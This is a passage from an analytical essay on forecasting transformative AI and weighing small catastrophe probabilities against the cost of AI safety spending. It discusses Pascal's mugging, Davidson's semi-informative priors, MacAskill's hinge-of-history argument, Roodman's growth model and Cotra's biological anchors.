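The chance that the report is wrong is probably higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many papers have flaws that don't warrant retraction. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on getting them right. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15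 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

Their main example is particle colliders, which some people feared might create a form of matter that would consume the Earth. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York put the chance below two in a billion per year. The argument had about thirty steps. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of a flaw somewhere would be 0.3%, far larger than the risk the analysis was meant to measure. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived similar natural collisions, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, however likely destruction was. The physicist Max Tegmark and the philosopher Nick Bostrom corrected this after the collider had been running for five years, and their new estimate was lower, at less than one in a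 trillion.

Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, an unsound argument can overstate a danger as easily as understate it, but when an estimate is one in a billion, almost any other figure is higher. The same reasoning lowers very high estimates, so it also counts against being 99.9% sure that AI will arrive by 2036. Estimates in the middle hardly change. In their example, the correction moves a risk of 10% to 10.001%.

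Model error is a serious problem for Grilo's one in ten million and a minor one for the doubter's 2%. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Grilo's reasoning is unsound, and that if it is, the ten-year risk is 0.1% (the doubter's 2% multiplied by a conditional risk of 5%). The combined risk is then about one in 100,000, a hundred times his figure. Allowing for error therefore rules out extreme confidence, but someone in Grilo's position could still refuse to spend $10 billion on a programme that removed 1% of the risk, because even at the corrected figure it would be worth only about $330 million.

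### Probabilities too small to count

In the formula, a large enough loss can make up for any probability, however small. Some philosophers think this shows that something is wrong with multiplying probabilities by stakes. In *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, claiming to have magical powers and promising to reward him the next day. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has the powers and will keep the promise. The wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days. Pascal's expected gain is 100 days, compared with the one he would give up, and because he always maximises expected value, he hands over the wallet.

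The trick works because the mugger can always raise the offer. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021) gives a version without magic, in which a stranger in a pub wants a free pint. The stranger argues from the size of humanity's future and the infinitesimal chance that an everyday action will affect it.

A natural response is to treat probabilities below some small cutoff as zero, whatever the stakes, as Monton (2019) argues we should in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the French naturalist Buffon chose a cutoff of one in 10,000 in 1777 because that was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, and a healthy man of that age didn't worry about it. The philosopher Petra Kosonen, in *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, reports that Condorcet chose one in 144,768 on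 similar grounds, and that Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, though Monton allows that reasonable people may set it differently.

The next table compares these cutoffs with some probabilities from the debate about AI. The donation figure comes from a paper by Kosonen that *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* condenses. She assumes that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction over the next century and that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk.

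| Probability or cutoff | Size |
|---|---|
| Transformative AI by the end of 2036 (the doubter) | 1 in 50 |
| The same, followed by catastrophe, at 5% conditional risk | 1 in 1,000 |
| *Buffon's cutoff* | 1 in 10,000 |
| The $10 billion programme prevents that catastrophe, if it removes 1% of the risk | 1 in 100,000 |
| *Condorcet's cutoff* | 1 in 144,768 |
| Human extinction within ten years (Grilo) | 1 in 10 million |
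| A $10,000 donation to AI safety prevents extinction (Kosonen's assumptions) | 1 in 10 billion |
| *Monton's cutoff* | 1 in 2 quadrillion |
| The mugger keeps his promise | 1 in 10 quadrillion |

A 1% chance is a hundred times Buffon's cutoff and 20 trillion times Monton's, so it is not small in the sense these philosophers mean. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the warnings that engineers gave before the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster. It dismisses the mugging objection because the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

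The objection is stronger when applied to the probability that an action makes a difference. By the doubter's estimate, the $10 billion programme has a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, which Buffon would have ignored, and a single donor's chance is far smaller. Kosonen considers this the strongest way to use a cutoff against work on existential risk. She replies with the example of an asteroid approaching the Earth and many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of hitting it. If everyone ignores tiny chances, nobody fires and the asteroid hits the Earth, although firing all the systems would almost certainly have stopped it. A commenter on the summary objects that people choose only their own actions, so it is unclear why they should care what everyone could achieve together. That is a real difficulty for an individual donor, but a government deciding on the whole programme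 can choose for everyone at once.

People also act on small chances of making a difference without seeming irrational. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on an effective altruism forum, gives the examples of voting and safety inspection. Skipping one inspection rarely causes a disaster, but people admire thorough inspectors. On the doubter's figures, the $10 billion programme looks much like ordinary safety spending. It costs each American about $30 and lowers each one's risk of death by one in 100,000, which is worth $100 if a life is valued at $10 million.

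One problem with cutoffs is that the result depends on how finely one describes the outcomes. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10⁶⁷, yet some order must come up. Kosonen points out that the probability of a catastrophic pandemic could similarly fall below the cutoff for every hour of the century, even if one was quite likely to happen at some point. The philosopher Nicholas Smith lets the cutoff vary from one decision to another, so that nobody has to ignore half a million separate one-in-a-million dangers. Under a different method, *tail discounting*, one ignores only the very best and very worst outcomes when they are improbable enough. Kosonen thinks this would not exclude human extinction, since both better and worse outcomes are likely enough. But she says someone who used it could be led into paying for something they could have kept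 for free.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a more general difficulty. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 99.9%, then for one that gives a hundred years with a slightly lower probability. Each further exchange also multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by a thousandth of its value, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 exchanges, her chance of surviving the night is less than one in 10²¹, and she dies.

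She can avoid this by refusing one of the exchanges, but then she must hold that at some point no increase in the prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in its probability. Beckstead and Thomas call theories with this consequence *timid*, and theories on which she should accept the whole series *reckless*. Her only other option is to deny that a series of improvements always ends in something better than the start.

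Timid theories usually put an upper limit on value. This can make the importance of what we do depend on things we can't affect. If enough good lives had already existed in distant galaxies, the universe might be so close to the limit that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost nothing. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) makes a similar objection using events in ancient Egypt, and concludes that refusing to chase tiny chances of vast value has severe drawbacks. Beckstead and Thomas don't think recklessness is any better. A reckless theory ranks any chance of an infinite reward, however slight, above every guaranteed finite one.

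This dispute is unsettled, but an argument that starts from a 1% chance of arrival doesn't depend on the answer. The dispute matters more for people who defend very small projects by appealing to a vast future. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives them another reason for caution, which is that evidence is usually too coarse to determine the probability of a very improbable outcome. Nobody could tell whether a donor's chance of preventing extinction is one in 10 billion or one in 100 billion, though the donation would be ten times as valuable in the first case.

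### Published estimates

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply standard cost-benefit analysis to global catastrophes, which they define as events that kill at least five billion people. Mostly following Toby Ord's earlier estimates, they put the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war. If these risks are independent, they combine to about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if spread evenly. With a world population of roughly nine billion, this gives an American about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe during the next decade, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

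Shulman and Thornley conclude that governments should spend much more on prevention, even if they care only about people alive today. The figure they use for AI risk is the least certain, as they acknowledge. It comes from Ord, who multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20% risk of existential catastrophe if it came. The result is 10% for the century, or about 1% per decade if spread evenly, which is ten times the doubter's figure for the decade to 2036. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the most dangerous period for AI may be more than a decade away, which would lower the figure for this decade and raise it for later ones. At 1% per decade, the $10 billion programme would be worth its cost if it removed about 0.03% of the risk.

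A programme can pass such a test without being the best use of the money. On Kosonen's assumptions, a $10,000 donation to AI safety saves an expected 0.8 lives among the eight billion people now alive, while the same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, saves about 2.5. AI safety saves more only if future people count too, although she calculates that humanity would need to last just another 265 years for that to be the case.

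Some writers count all the people who might ever live, which makes L so large that the dismissal threshold falls almost to zero. Thorstad argues that they greatly overstate the stakes, because surviving one danger leaves humanity exposed to the next. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last five centuries, including this one. Removing all of this century's risk therefore gains 20% of five centuries, which is one century. If the risk is 1% per century, humanity can expect to last a hundred centuries if it survives this one, and removing this century's risk gains 1% of a hundred, which is also one century. A higher risk per century therefore doesn't make it more valuable to remove the risk for one century.

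The gain is much larger only if the risk soon falls for good, as the "time of perils" hypothesis holds, and Thorstad thinks the case for that is weak. His argument weakens any attempt to use the value of a vast future to justify a programme that removes almost none of the risk. It doesn't affect the $3,300 trillion in the worked example, which counts only Americans alive today.

Jones also leaves out future generations. He compares AI with Covid-19, which had a death rate of about 0.3%. Americans responded by giving up nearly 4% of GDP through reduced economic activity, though he doubts that was the right amount. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of GDP per head. If the danger lies within the next two decades, that could justify spending about 5% of GDP each year, provided the spending works.

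Jones's formal model covers a single ten-year period. If nobody spends anything on prevention, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of it. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. On these assumptions, Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. He also ran ten million simulations with a range of values for each assumption. The optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs. In a third of them it was zero, usually because the risk was low or spending did little to reduce it. If the starting risk is 0.1%, the doubter's own figure for the decade, and Jones's other central assumptions are unchanged, the best policy is to spend nothing.

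The high figures are hard to reconcile with the value Jones puts on life. After adjusting for age and the delay, he values a person's remaining life at about 120 years of income, so cutting the risk of death by a third of a percentage point is worth 0.4 years of income. Spending 15.8% of income for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of income, four times as much. In the March 2025 version of the model, Jones appears to compare one year's cost with the benefit of ten years' spending. In his test, a score above 1 justifies spending something, and his central case scores 3. If all ten years of spending count as a cost, the score falls to 0.3, and even a 1% risk doesn't justify any spending.

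That result depends heavily on Jones's assumption that money would achieve little. A year of American GDP is about $28 trillion, so on his central assumptions the first $10 billion would remove only about 0.012% of the risk. Kosonen assumes that $1 billion removes 1% of it, which makes each dollar about 800 times as effective. Neither figure comes from measuring what safety work has achieved. Jones's figure may be too low for early spending, because in his model the hundredth billion does almost as much good as the first, and researchers would probably do some of the cheapest and most useful work early. For a $1 billion programme and a conditional risk of 5%, the dismissal threshold is 0.06% on Kosonen's assumption and about 49% on Jones's.

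## Starting probabilities before looking at AI itself

The doubter's 2% for the decade to 2036 is an invented figure. A real doubter needs a basis for estimating the probability that the technology will arrive before she can compare it with a dismissal threshold. Many people start from a feeling that the idea is too wild to believe.

In his 2021 essay *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky tries to turn this feeling into an argument. If a founder says her startup will be the next Google, listeners can doubt it without finding a flaw in her business plan, because there may be millions of startups and almost none end up like Google. Someone who predicts that college will be obsolete in ten years has to explain why the coming decade will differ from all the past decades in which colleges did fine. In both cases the listener starts with a *prior*, the probability they give the claim before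 weighing the specific evidence. The lower the prior, the heavier the *burden of proof*, meaning the strength of evidence needed to make the claim believable.

One can measure this burden with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Karnofsky defended a probability of more than 10% for transformative AI by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. He admitted that he had at first found such forecasts too wild. He then considered the priors that might justify this reaction and decided that they didn't. Apart from the history of AI hype, these priors were mostly general facts about research, economic growth and humanity's place in time.

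### Counting the years of failure

Perhaps the simplest prior comes from how long people have been trying. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of N days. He assumed the sun has a fixed but unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any observations, every value of this chance between 0 and 1 is equally likely. His answer, the *rule of succession*, is (N + 1)/(N + 2). It amounts to adding two imaginary days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

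In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) applies the rule to AGI, counting each year without it as a failure. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money. He starts counting from 1956, the usual date for the founding of the field. After 64 years of failure by the end of 2020, the rule gives a 1 in 66 chance of AGI in 2021 and about a 20% chance by the end of 2036.

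Davidson thinks this is much too high. Laplace's rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years, and nobody who knew how long ambitious research takes would have accepted that in 1956. The figures also depend on how one divides time into attempts. If each attempt lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years becomes 99%.

He therefore replaces the 50% with a *first-trial probability*, f, that the forecaster has to choose and defend. After n failures, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is 1/(1/f + n). To find the chance of at least one success in the next k attempts, one multiplies together the chances that each of them fails, and subtracts the result from 1. Almost everything cancels, leaving

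P(success in the next k attempts) = k / (1/f + n + k − 1).

Setting f at 1/2 gives Laplace's rule again. Davidson's central choice is 1/300, which is the same as guessing in 1956 that AGI was as likely as not to arrive within 299 years. At the end of 2021, after 65 years of failure, the chance of success in the next 15 years was then

15 / (300 + 65 + 14) ≈ 4.0%.

The report itself gives 4.2%, because Davidson starts a year earlier, with 64 failures and 16 years to go. On the same convention there will have been 70 failures by the end of 2026, and the chance of AGI in the ten years after that is

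10 / (300 + 70 + 9) ≈ 2.6%.

Nearly all of the fall from 4.2% to 2.6% comes from there being fewer years left until 2036. The six extra failures hardly matter, and the chance of success in the next sixteen years is still 4.2%. (Counting those six years as failures assumes Davidson's demanding definition of AGI.)

The doubter's 2% for the coming decade is close to this prior's estimate. But she gives a 10% chance of arrival within twenty years and 30% within thirty, while the formula gives 5.1% and 7.5%. She needs some further reason to put so much probability on the 2040s and 2050s.

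The formula doesn't require literal attempts at AGI, because one can treat it as a probability distribution over how many years of work AGI takes, with a median of 299 and a long tail. A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a 2022 explanation of the method, objects that there was never a clear-cut "first trial" of AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability, and calls the method useless. AI research is indeed not a series of identical attempts, and AGI was less likely to appear in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson argues, though he admits not conclusively, that other reasonable distributions would change his answer by less than a factor of two. He also simulated versions in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the early years, but after about fifty years they agreed with the simple version to within a factor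 of two, as long as he assumed nothing about how many steps were left.

### Choosing a reference class

The answer depends far more on f than on anything else in the formula. Davidson chooses f by looking at *reference classes*, which are groups of past cases that resemble the new one in some relevant way. He uses four reference classes and thinks the arguments from all of them are fairly weak.

He gives most weight to technologies that a serious scientific field set out to build. He lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failures, he discounts it heavily and conservatively estimates a 25% chance of AGI within a century of work, which gives the 1/300 figure.

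Another class provides a check on excessive optimism. If the same reasoning gave a high probability to every ambitious technology that researchers are now pursuing, we would expect several revolutions per decade. Davidson supposes that there are ten such technologies and that fewer than one in twenty of them will arrive in a given decade, which suggests keeping f below about 1/100.

Davidson finds the history of inventions that transformed work and society somewhat informative. Such inventions are rare, and AGI would be one of them, so its probability can't exceed the probability that any such invention arrives. This gives him a ceiling of 1 in 130 per year. He finds mathematics least informative. Researchers have about a 1 in 170 chance per year of settling a given notable open conjecture. The data on conjectures are the best of the four, but he doubts that proving a theorem is much like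 building AGI.

The table shows what different choices imply, using his formula and 70 years of failure.

| First-trial probability | Where it comes from | Chance of AGI in the first century of work | Chance in 2027–2036, given failure so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | Laplace's rule | 99% | 12% |
| 1 in 50 | Optimistic reading of scientific fields | 67% | 7.8% |
| 1 in 100 | Top of Davidson's preferred range | 50% | 5.6% |
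| 1 in 170 | Mathematical conjectures | 37% | 4.0% |
| 1 in 300 | Davidson's central choice | 25% | 2.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | Bottom of his preferred range | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 3,000 | Lowest he thinks easy to defend | 3% | 0.3% |
| 1 in 10,000 | A firm sceptic | 1% | 0.1% |

Seventy years of failure should lower an optimist's estimate much more than a sceptic's. Someone who began with a yearly probability of 1 in 50 should by now have cut it to 1 in 120, but someone who began with 1 in 10,000 should have cut it only to 1 in 10,070, because she expected seventy years of failure anyway.

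### Counting researchers and computing power

This calculation gives a year of AI research in 1960, when the field was tiny, the same weight as a year in the 2020s. Davidson therefore tries two other ways of counting attempts.

In the first, an attempt is a 1% increase in the total time that researchers have ever spent on AI. A field that grows faster gets through more of these each year. The effective number of researchers in the United States, across all fields, grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, and Davidson takes this as the normal pace that his 1/300 had assumed. The number of peer-reviewed AI papers grew by 11.4% a year over two decades, so he puts the growth of AI research at about 11%. At that pace each calendar year contains about two and a half normal ones. The 64 years up to 2020 count as 159, the next 16 count as 40, and the chance of AGI by 2036 becomes

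40 / (300 + 159 + 39) ≈ 8%,

about double the original figure. There are now more past failures as well as more future attempts, but the 300 in the denominator stays the same, so the future attempts have the larger effect.

The second alternative counts 1% increases in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system. In 2020 that system was GPT-3, which cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumed that by 2036 computing would be a hundred times cheaper and the largest training run would cost between $100 million, a level companies have already passed, and $100 billion. On those assumptions, the computing power used in the largest run would grow between 2,000-fold and two-million-fold in sixteen years. He guessed that doubling the total research effort helps as much as five doublings of computing power, and got a probability of 7% by 2036 for the lower spending and 13% for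 the higher. He raised his central figure for this method to 15% after making comparisons with the computation done by brains and by evolution, and using a later starting date.

These higher figures depend on the growth continuing. If the number of researchers levelled off, each further 1% would take longer than the last, and the yearly chance would fall.

For his overall estimate, Davidson initially gave each of the three ways of counting a weight of 30% and the possibility that AGI can't be built a weight of 10%. He then adjusted the weights for the failure to build AGI by 2020. The next table compares his results with Karnofsky's forecasts. Its last column shows the burden of proof, which is how many times likelier the evidence about AI itself would have to be if Karnofsky's claim were true than if it were false. Both sets of figures date from 2021.

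| By the end of | Davidson's central estimate | His range | Karnofsky's forecast | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% | over 10% | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% | about 50% | 7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% | about 67% | 8 |

A burden of seven or eight is not heavy. It may be slightly lighter than that, because Davidson forecast AGI, while Karnofsky forecast transformative AI, which could arrive without AGI.

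Davidson left out all evidence about what AI systems could do. He recognised that this made his near-term probabilities too high, since in 2021 nobody expected AGI within a year or two. He calculated that people who could rule out AGI until the end of 2025 should reduce the 8% to 4.6%. Those years have passed, so 4.6% is closer to what his method implies today, though a proper update would also replace his guesses about research and spending with the actual figures.

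### The most important century

If AI is about to settle humanity's whole future, people alive today hold a position that almost nobody else in history will have held. Some people find AI forecasts hard to believe for this reason.

The philosopher William MacAskill makes this objection precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020). He defines how influential a time is by how much good a person could expect to do by spending a given amount of resources then. He considers the claim that we are among the most influential people who will ever live, out of an astronomical number. As a prior, he suggests that we each reason as if we had been placed at random among all those people. The chance that a randomly chosen UK resident is one of the thousand strongest people in the country is a thousand divided by the population. Similarly, if a hundred trillion people are still to come, the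 chance of being among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. The chance is far lower if humanity settles other stars.

Evidence can easily overcome a low prior in some cases. Any particular order of a shuffled pack is extremely improbable, yet we believe what we see when the cards are dealt. But if the cards come out in perfect order, from the two of clubs upwards, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is "fishy" in the same way, because a fairly plausible alternative is that we have reasoned badly. What happens around us always looks important. In the third century BC, Li Si, an adviser to the ruler of Qin, urged him to conquer his rivals because "this is the one moment in 10,000 ages".

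Raising a probability from one in a hundred million to one in ten takes evidence that is about ten million times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. MacAskill notes that this ratio is about 3 for a randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance. The case for a decisive AI transition consists mostly of informal arguments, and he doesn't see how they could provide evidence millions of times stronger than such a trial.

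Karnofsky had put the chance that this is the most important century, in some sense, at 15–30%, and he says an argument like MacAskill's was probably the main source of his own past hesitation. He replies that we already know a good deal about where we are in history. If humanity has billions of years ahead of it, we are among the very earliest people, and the events that decide whether it spreads through the galaxy probably come early. He thinks a 10% chance that people will launch a stable civilisation across the galaxy within the next hundred centuries is reasonable, which gives each of those centuries about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being the one in which it happens. This century is also unusual because the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another eighty centuries.

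Starting from one in a thousand, Karnofsky still needs evidence that is between about 180 and 430 times likelier if he is right than if he is wrong. That is a demanding requirement, but the ratio is tens of thousands of times smaller than the one MacAskill's starting probability requires. MacAskill allows that our early position could make the next few centuries unusually influential, though he says it gives no reason to pick out our own lifetimes. That is fair, but the concession removes most of the original improbability. If the decisive time lies somewhere in the next five centuries and nothing favours one over another, this century has a one in five chance of containing it. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen also criticises the argument in *The hinge of history hypothesis* (2022), objecting that MacAskill's definition of influence leaves important ambiguities unresolved.

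The prior concerns influence over the whole future, which most AI forecasts don't cover. AGI could arrive in 2035 without making 2035 the most influential year ever. MacAskill is arguing against a longer scenario, in which superintelligence arrives soon, quickly gains control and fixes the course of civilisation for good. One can find that permanent outcome incredible and still expect superintelligence to arrive soon. A government that used AI to override everyone else for fifty years would be a disaster for the people living under it, even if later centuries turned out to be more influential.

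Karnofsky objects more generally to arguments of this type: most people who say that their cause matters more than any other are wrong, but someone who rejected all such claims would also reject them in the one century when they were true. This shows why someone with a low prior should look at the evidence before dismissing the claim, but it doesn't show that the prior should be higher, because a rule that fails in the most important case can still be right nearly every time.

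### The record of economic growth

Economic history gives sceptics a stronger argument. American income per head has grown steadily since 1820, by about 1.7% a year, even as railways, electricity and computers arrived. Sceptics argue that if AI were about to transform the world, growth should already be speeding up. Karnofsky finds this reasonable and says it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts of transformative AI by 2036.

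*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) looks at a longer period, using estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BC. The estimates are rough, but they leave little doubt that the economy has tended to grow faster as it has become larger. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019, while early doublings must have taken millennia.

Roodman's technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, estimates that the growth rate rises in proportion to output raised to the power of 0.55. Each doubling of the economy makes it grow about 46% faster, so the next doubling takes about 68% as long. Without random shocks, infinitely many doublings would take a little over three times as long as the first one, so output would become infinite on a definite date. With shocks, Roodman's median date is 2047, give or take 16 years.

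Roodman takes the model's projection of infinite output, which is impossible, as a sign that the world economy is unstable and could surge or collapse, not as a literal prediction. He considers AI the most plausible cause of a surge. Forecasters usually ask instead about "explosive growth", meaning growth of more than 30% a year. Davidson writes in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives even odds of growth that fast by 2043. Karnofsky summarises the projection as explosive growth by 2043–2065.

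One forecast of this kind has already failed. In 1960 the scientist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the same sort of curve to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. They chose the day as a joke, but the curve was serious and matched two thousand years of data well. The population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

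Roodman's own tests show a similar weakness. He fitted his model to the data up to each date and checked how well it predicted what came next. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of his simulations, and since 1960 it has been lower than the model predicted. Karnofsky wrote in *AI Timelines*, also from 2021, that outside experts had not reviewed Roodman's work, although economists had reviewed a later report that drew on much of it.

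That later report, which Davidson wrote for Open Philanthropy, offers an explanation for both the long acceleration and the recent steadiness. For most of the past 10,000 years, higher output supported more people, and more people produced more ideas, which raised output again. This loop broke in the late nineteenth century because families in richer countries began to have fewer children. Capital and technology continued to accumulate, but without a growing supply of labour they could not keep growth accelerating.

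AI that could replace human workers might close the loop again by letting people turn extra output into extra labour. If this explanation is right, two centuries of steady growth are weak evidence against an explosion after such AI arrives, because growth was steady only while money couldn't quickly produce more labour. But the explanation also undermines the 2043–2065 date, because Roodman's curve continues as if the loop had never broken and so can't be used to predict when AI will close it. Davidson's report concludes that explosive growth and stagnation are both plausible, which removes one reason to dismiss transformative AI this century but gives little reason to expect it soon.

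### What a very low prior needs

The failure to build AGI so far can't by itself justify a probability as low as 0.1% per decade, the figure firm sceptics give. To reach that figure with Davidson's formula, a sceptic needs a first-trial probability of about 1 in 10,000. In 1956, that would have meant giving the new field only a 1% chance of succeeding within a century and expecting the work to take about ten thousand years. This view is possible, but it is a strong claim about a technology that most experts think feasible, and human brains already show that general intelligence can exist.

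People have tried to save labour since civilisation began, so we could instead count every year since 5000 BC as an attempt. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 would then fall to about 0.2%, whatever the first-trial probability. But this gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year with computers. Davidson tried weighting each year by population, by economic growth or by technical progress. The seven millennia before 1956 then count as only 140 to 220 modern years, and his central figure falls from 4.2% to about 3%.

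AGI may also be impossible to build. To get from 2.6% to 0.1% for that reason alone, she would have to be more than 96% sure that it's impossible.

A sceptic may prefer to start from the history of great transitions. There have been two in the past 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which gives a probability of 0.2% per decade. Counting only the past 300 years gives one transition in 300 years, or over 3% per decade. Davidson derives his ceiling of 1/130 from the same two events by assuming that transitions become more likely when technology advances faster. A sceptic who prefers 0.2% has to explain why the pace of invention shouldn't matter.

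Her best argument is that AGI needs several separate breakthroughs and more than one is still missing. If three are missing and they are independent, the chance that all three arrive in 2027–2036 is 12% × 12% × 12%, or about 0.2%, even if we apply Laplace's generous rule to each. This argument is close to fergusq's view that language models lack abilities AGI would need. But the result is no longer a prior, because someone has to examine current AI to say what is missing. The probability also rises over longer periods, and the same calculation gives 20% for the next hundred years.

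A decade of fast progress should raise most sceptics' probability of AGI. Suppose one of them is 90% confident in the 1 in 10,000 figure and gives the other 10% to Davidson's 1 in 300. Her overall probability for the coming decade is about 0.35%. She then learns that AI systems have quickly become much more capable at a wide range of work, and judges that this was ten times likelier if AGI is merely hard than if it is thousands of years away. Her confidence in the lower figure drops to 47%, and her probability of AGI in the coming decade rises to 1.4%. She can avoid this update only if she thinks such progress was equally likely either way, as someone would who considers current methods irrelevant to AGI. In 2021 Davidson listed writing a novel and conducting scientific research among the tasks that AI was nowhere near doing, and some of that list quickly became outdated.

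Priors give even less support to confidence that AGI is imminent. Davidson's aggressive overall estimate for 2036 is only 18%, even though it combines a high first-trial probability, a start date that is probably as late as 2000, and rapid growth in research and computing power. To raise the 2.6% for 2027–2036 to 90%, a forecaster would need evidence that is more than 300 times as likely if AGI is coming in that decade as if it isn't. Kokotajlo and others who expect AGI by about 2030 must therefore rely almost entirely on evidence from AI itself.

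Davidson's preferred range of first-trial probabilities, 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, gives a 0.9% to 5.6% chance of AGI in the coming decade. If we treat these figures as probabilities of transformative AI and keep the 5% conditional risk, we can calculate how much of the risk the $10 billion safety programme must remove to be worth its cost. It must remove about 0.23% of the risk if the probability of transformative AI is 2.6%, about 0.65% if it is 0.9%, and about 6% if it is the sceptic's 0.1%.

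## Forecasts from computing power and measured progress

Most of the evidence from AI itself consists of trends. Computing is getting cheaper, companies are spending more on training, and AI systems are completing longer tasks. To get a date from a trend, a forecaster chooses a quantity that is growing and decides what level would count as arrival. She is unsure of both the growth rate and that level, so she gives each a range. A computer then picks values from those ranges thousands of times and records when each simulated trend reaches its level. If 30% of the simulated dates fall before the end of 2036, the model's arrival credence for that date is 30%.

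The simulation only combines the forecaster's guesses. It doesn't test whether she chose a quantity that matters, or whether transformative technology will arrive when that quantity reaches the level she picked.

### Biological anchors

The best-known early model of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra projected growth in the amount of computation a developer could afford to use in training a single AI model. She compared this with an estimate of how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She drew on biology for that estimate because brains are the only working example of general intelligence.

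Cotra began with an estimate that a human brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. She then compared AI training with several biological processes and weighted each comparison.

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations | 5% |
| Neural network, short tasks | Training a model about as large as a brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 20% |
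| Neural network, medium tasks | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long tasks | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 15% |
| Genome | Training a model with about as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all nervous systems have performed since they first evolved, about 10⁴¹ operations | 10% |
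| None of these | More than any of the anchors implies | 10% |

Cotra's last step was to estimate when someone could pay for the computation needed. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years until it approached 1% of a large country's GDP. Combining these estimates gave a median date of about 2050 for transformative AI. Karnofsky summarised the result as a chance of more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

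Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, replied in a 2021 essay that the anchors don't constrain the answer. He argued that we can't infer how much computation an engineer needs from how much a brain or evolution used, because the amount needed depends on the engineer's methods, and nobody knows what methods will produce AGI. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar comparison with the brain in 1988 and expected machines of human ability by about 2010.

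He is right in one respect, because the date depends mostly on how Cotra weights the anchors, which is a matter of judgment. The lifetime and evolution anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. On Cotra's assumptions, the affordable amount of computation grows tenfold about every two and a half years, so getting from one to the other would take more than forty years, even if spending could keep growing for that long. But anyone who thinks AGI is too expensive to build this century still has to explain why it would take more computation than most of the anchors suggest.

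In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough to bring about other transformative advances. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, roughly four times as fast as Cotra had assumed. In a 2026 retrospective, the blogger Scott Alexander attributed most of the report's error to its underestimate of algorithmic progress.

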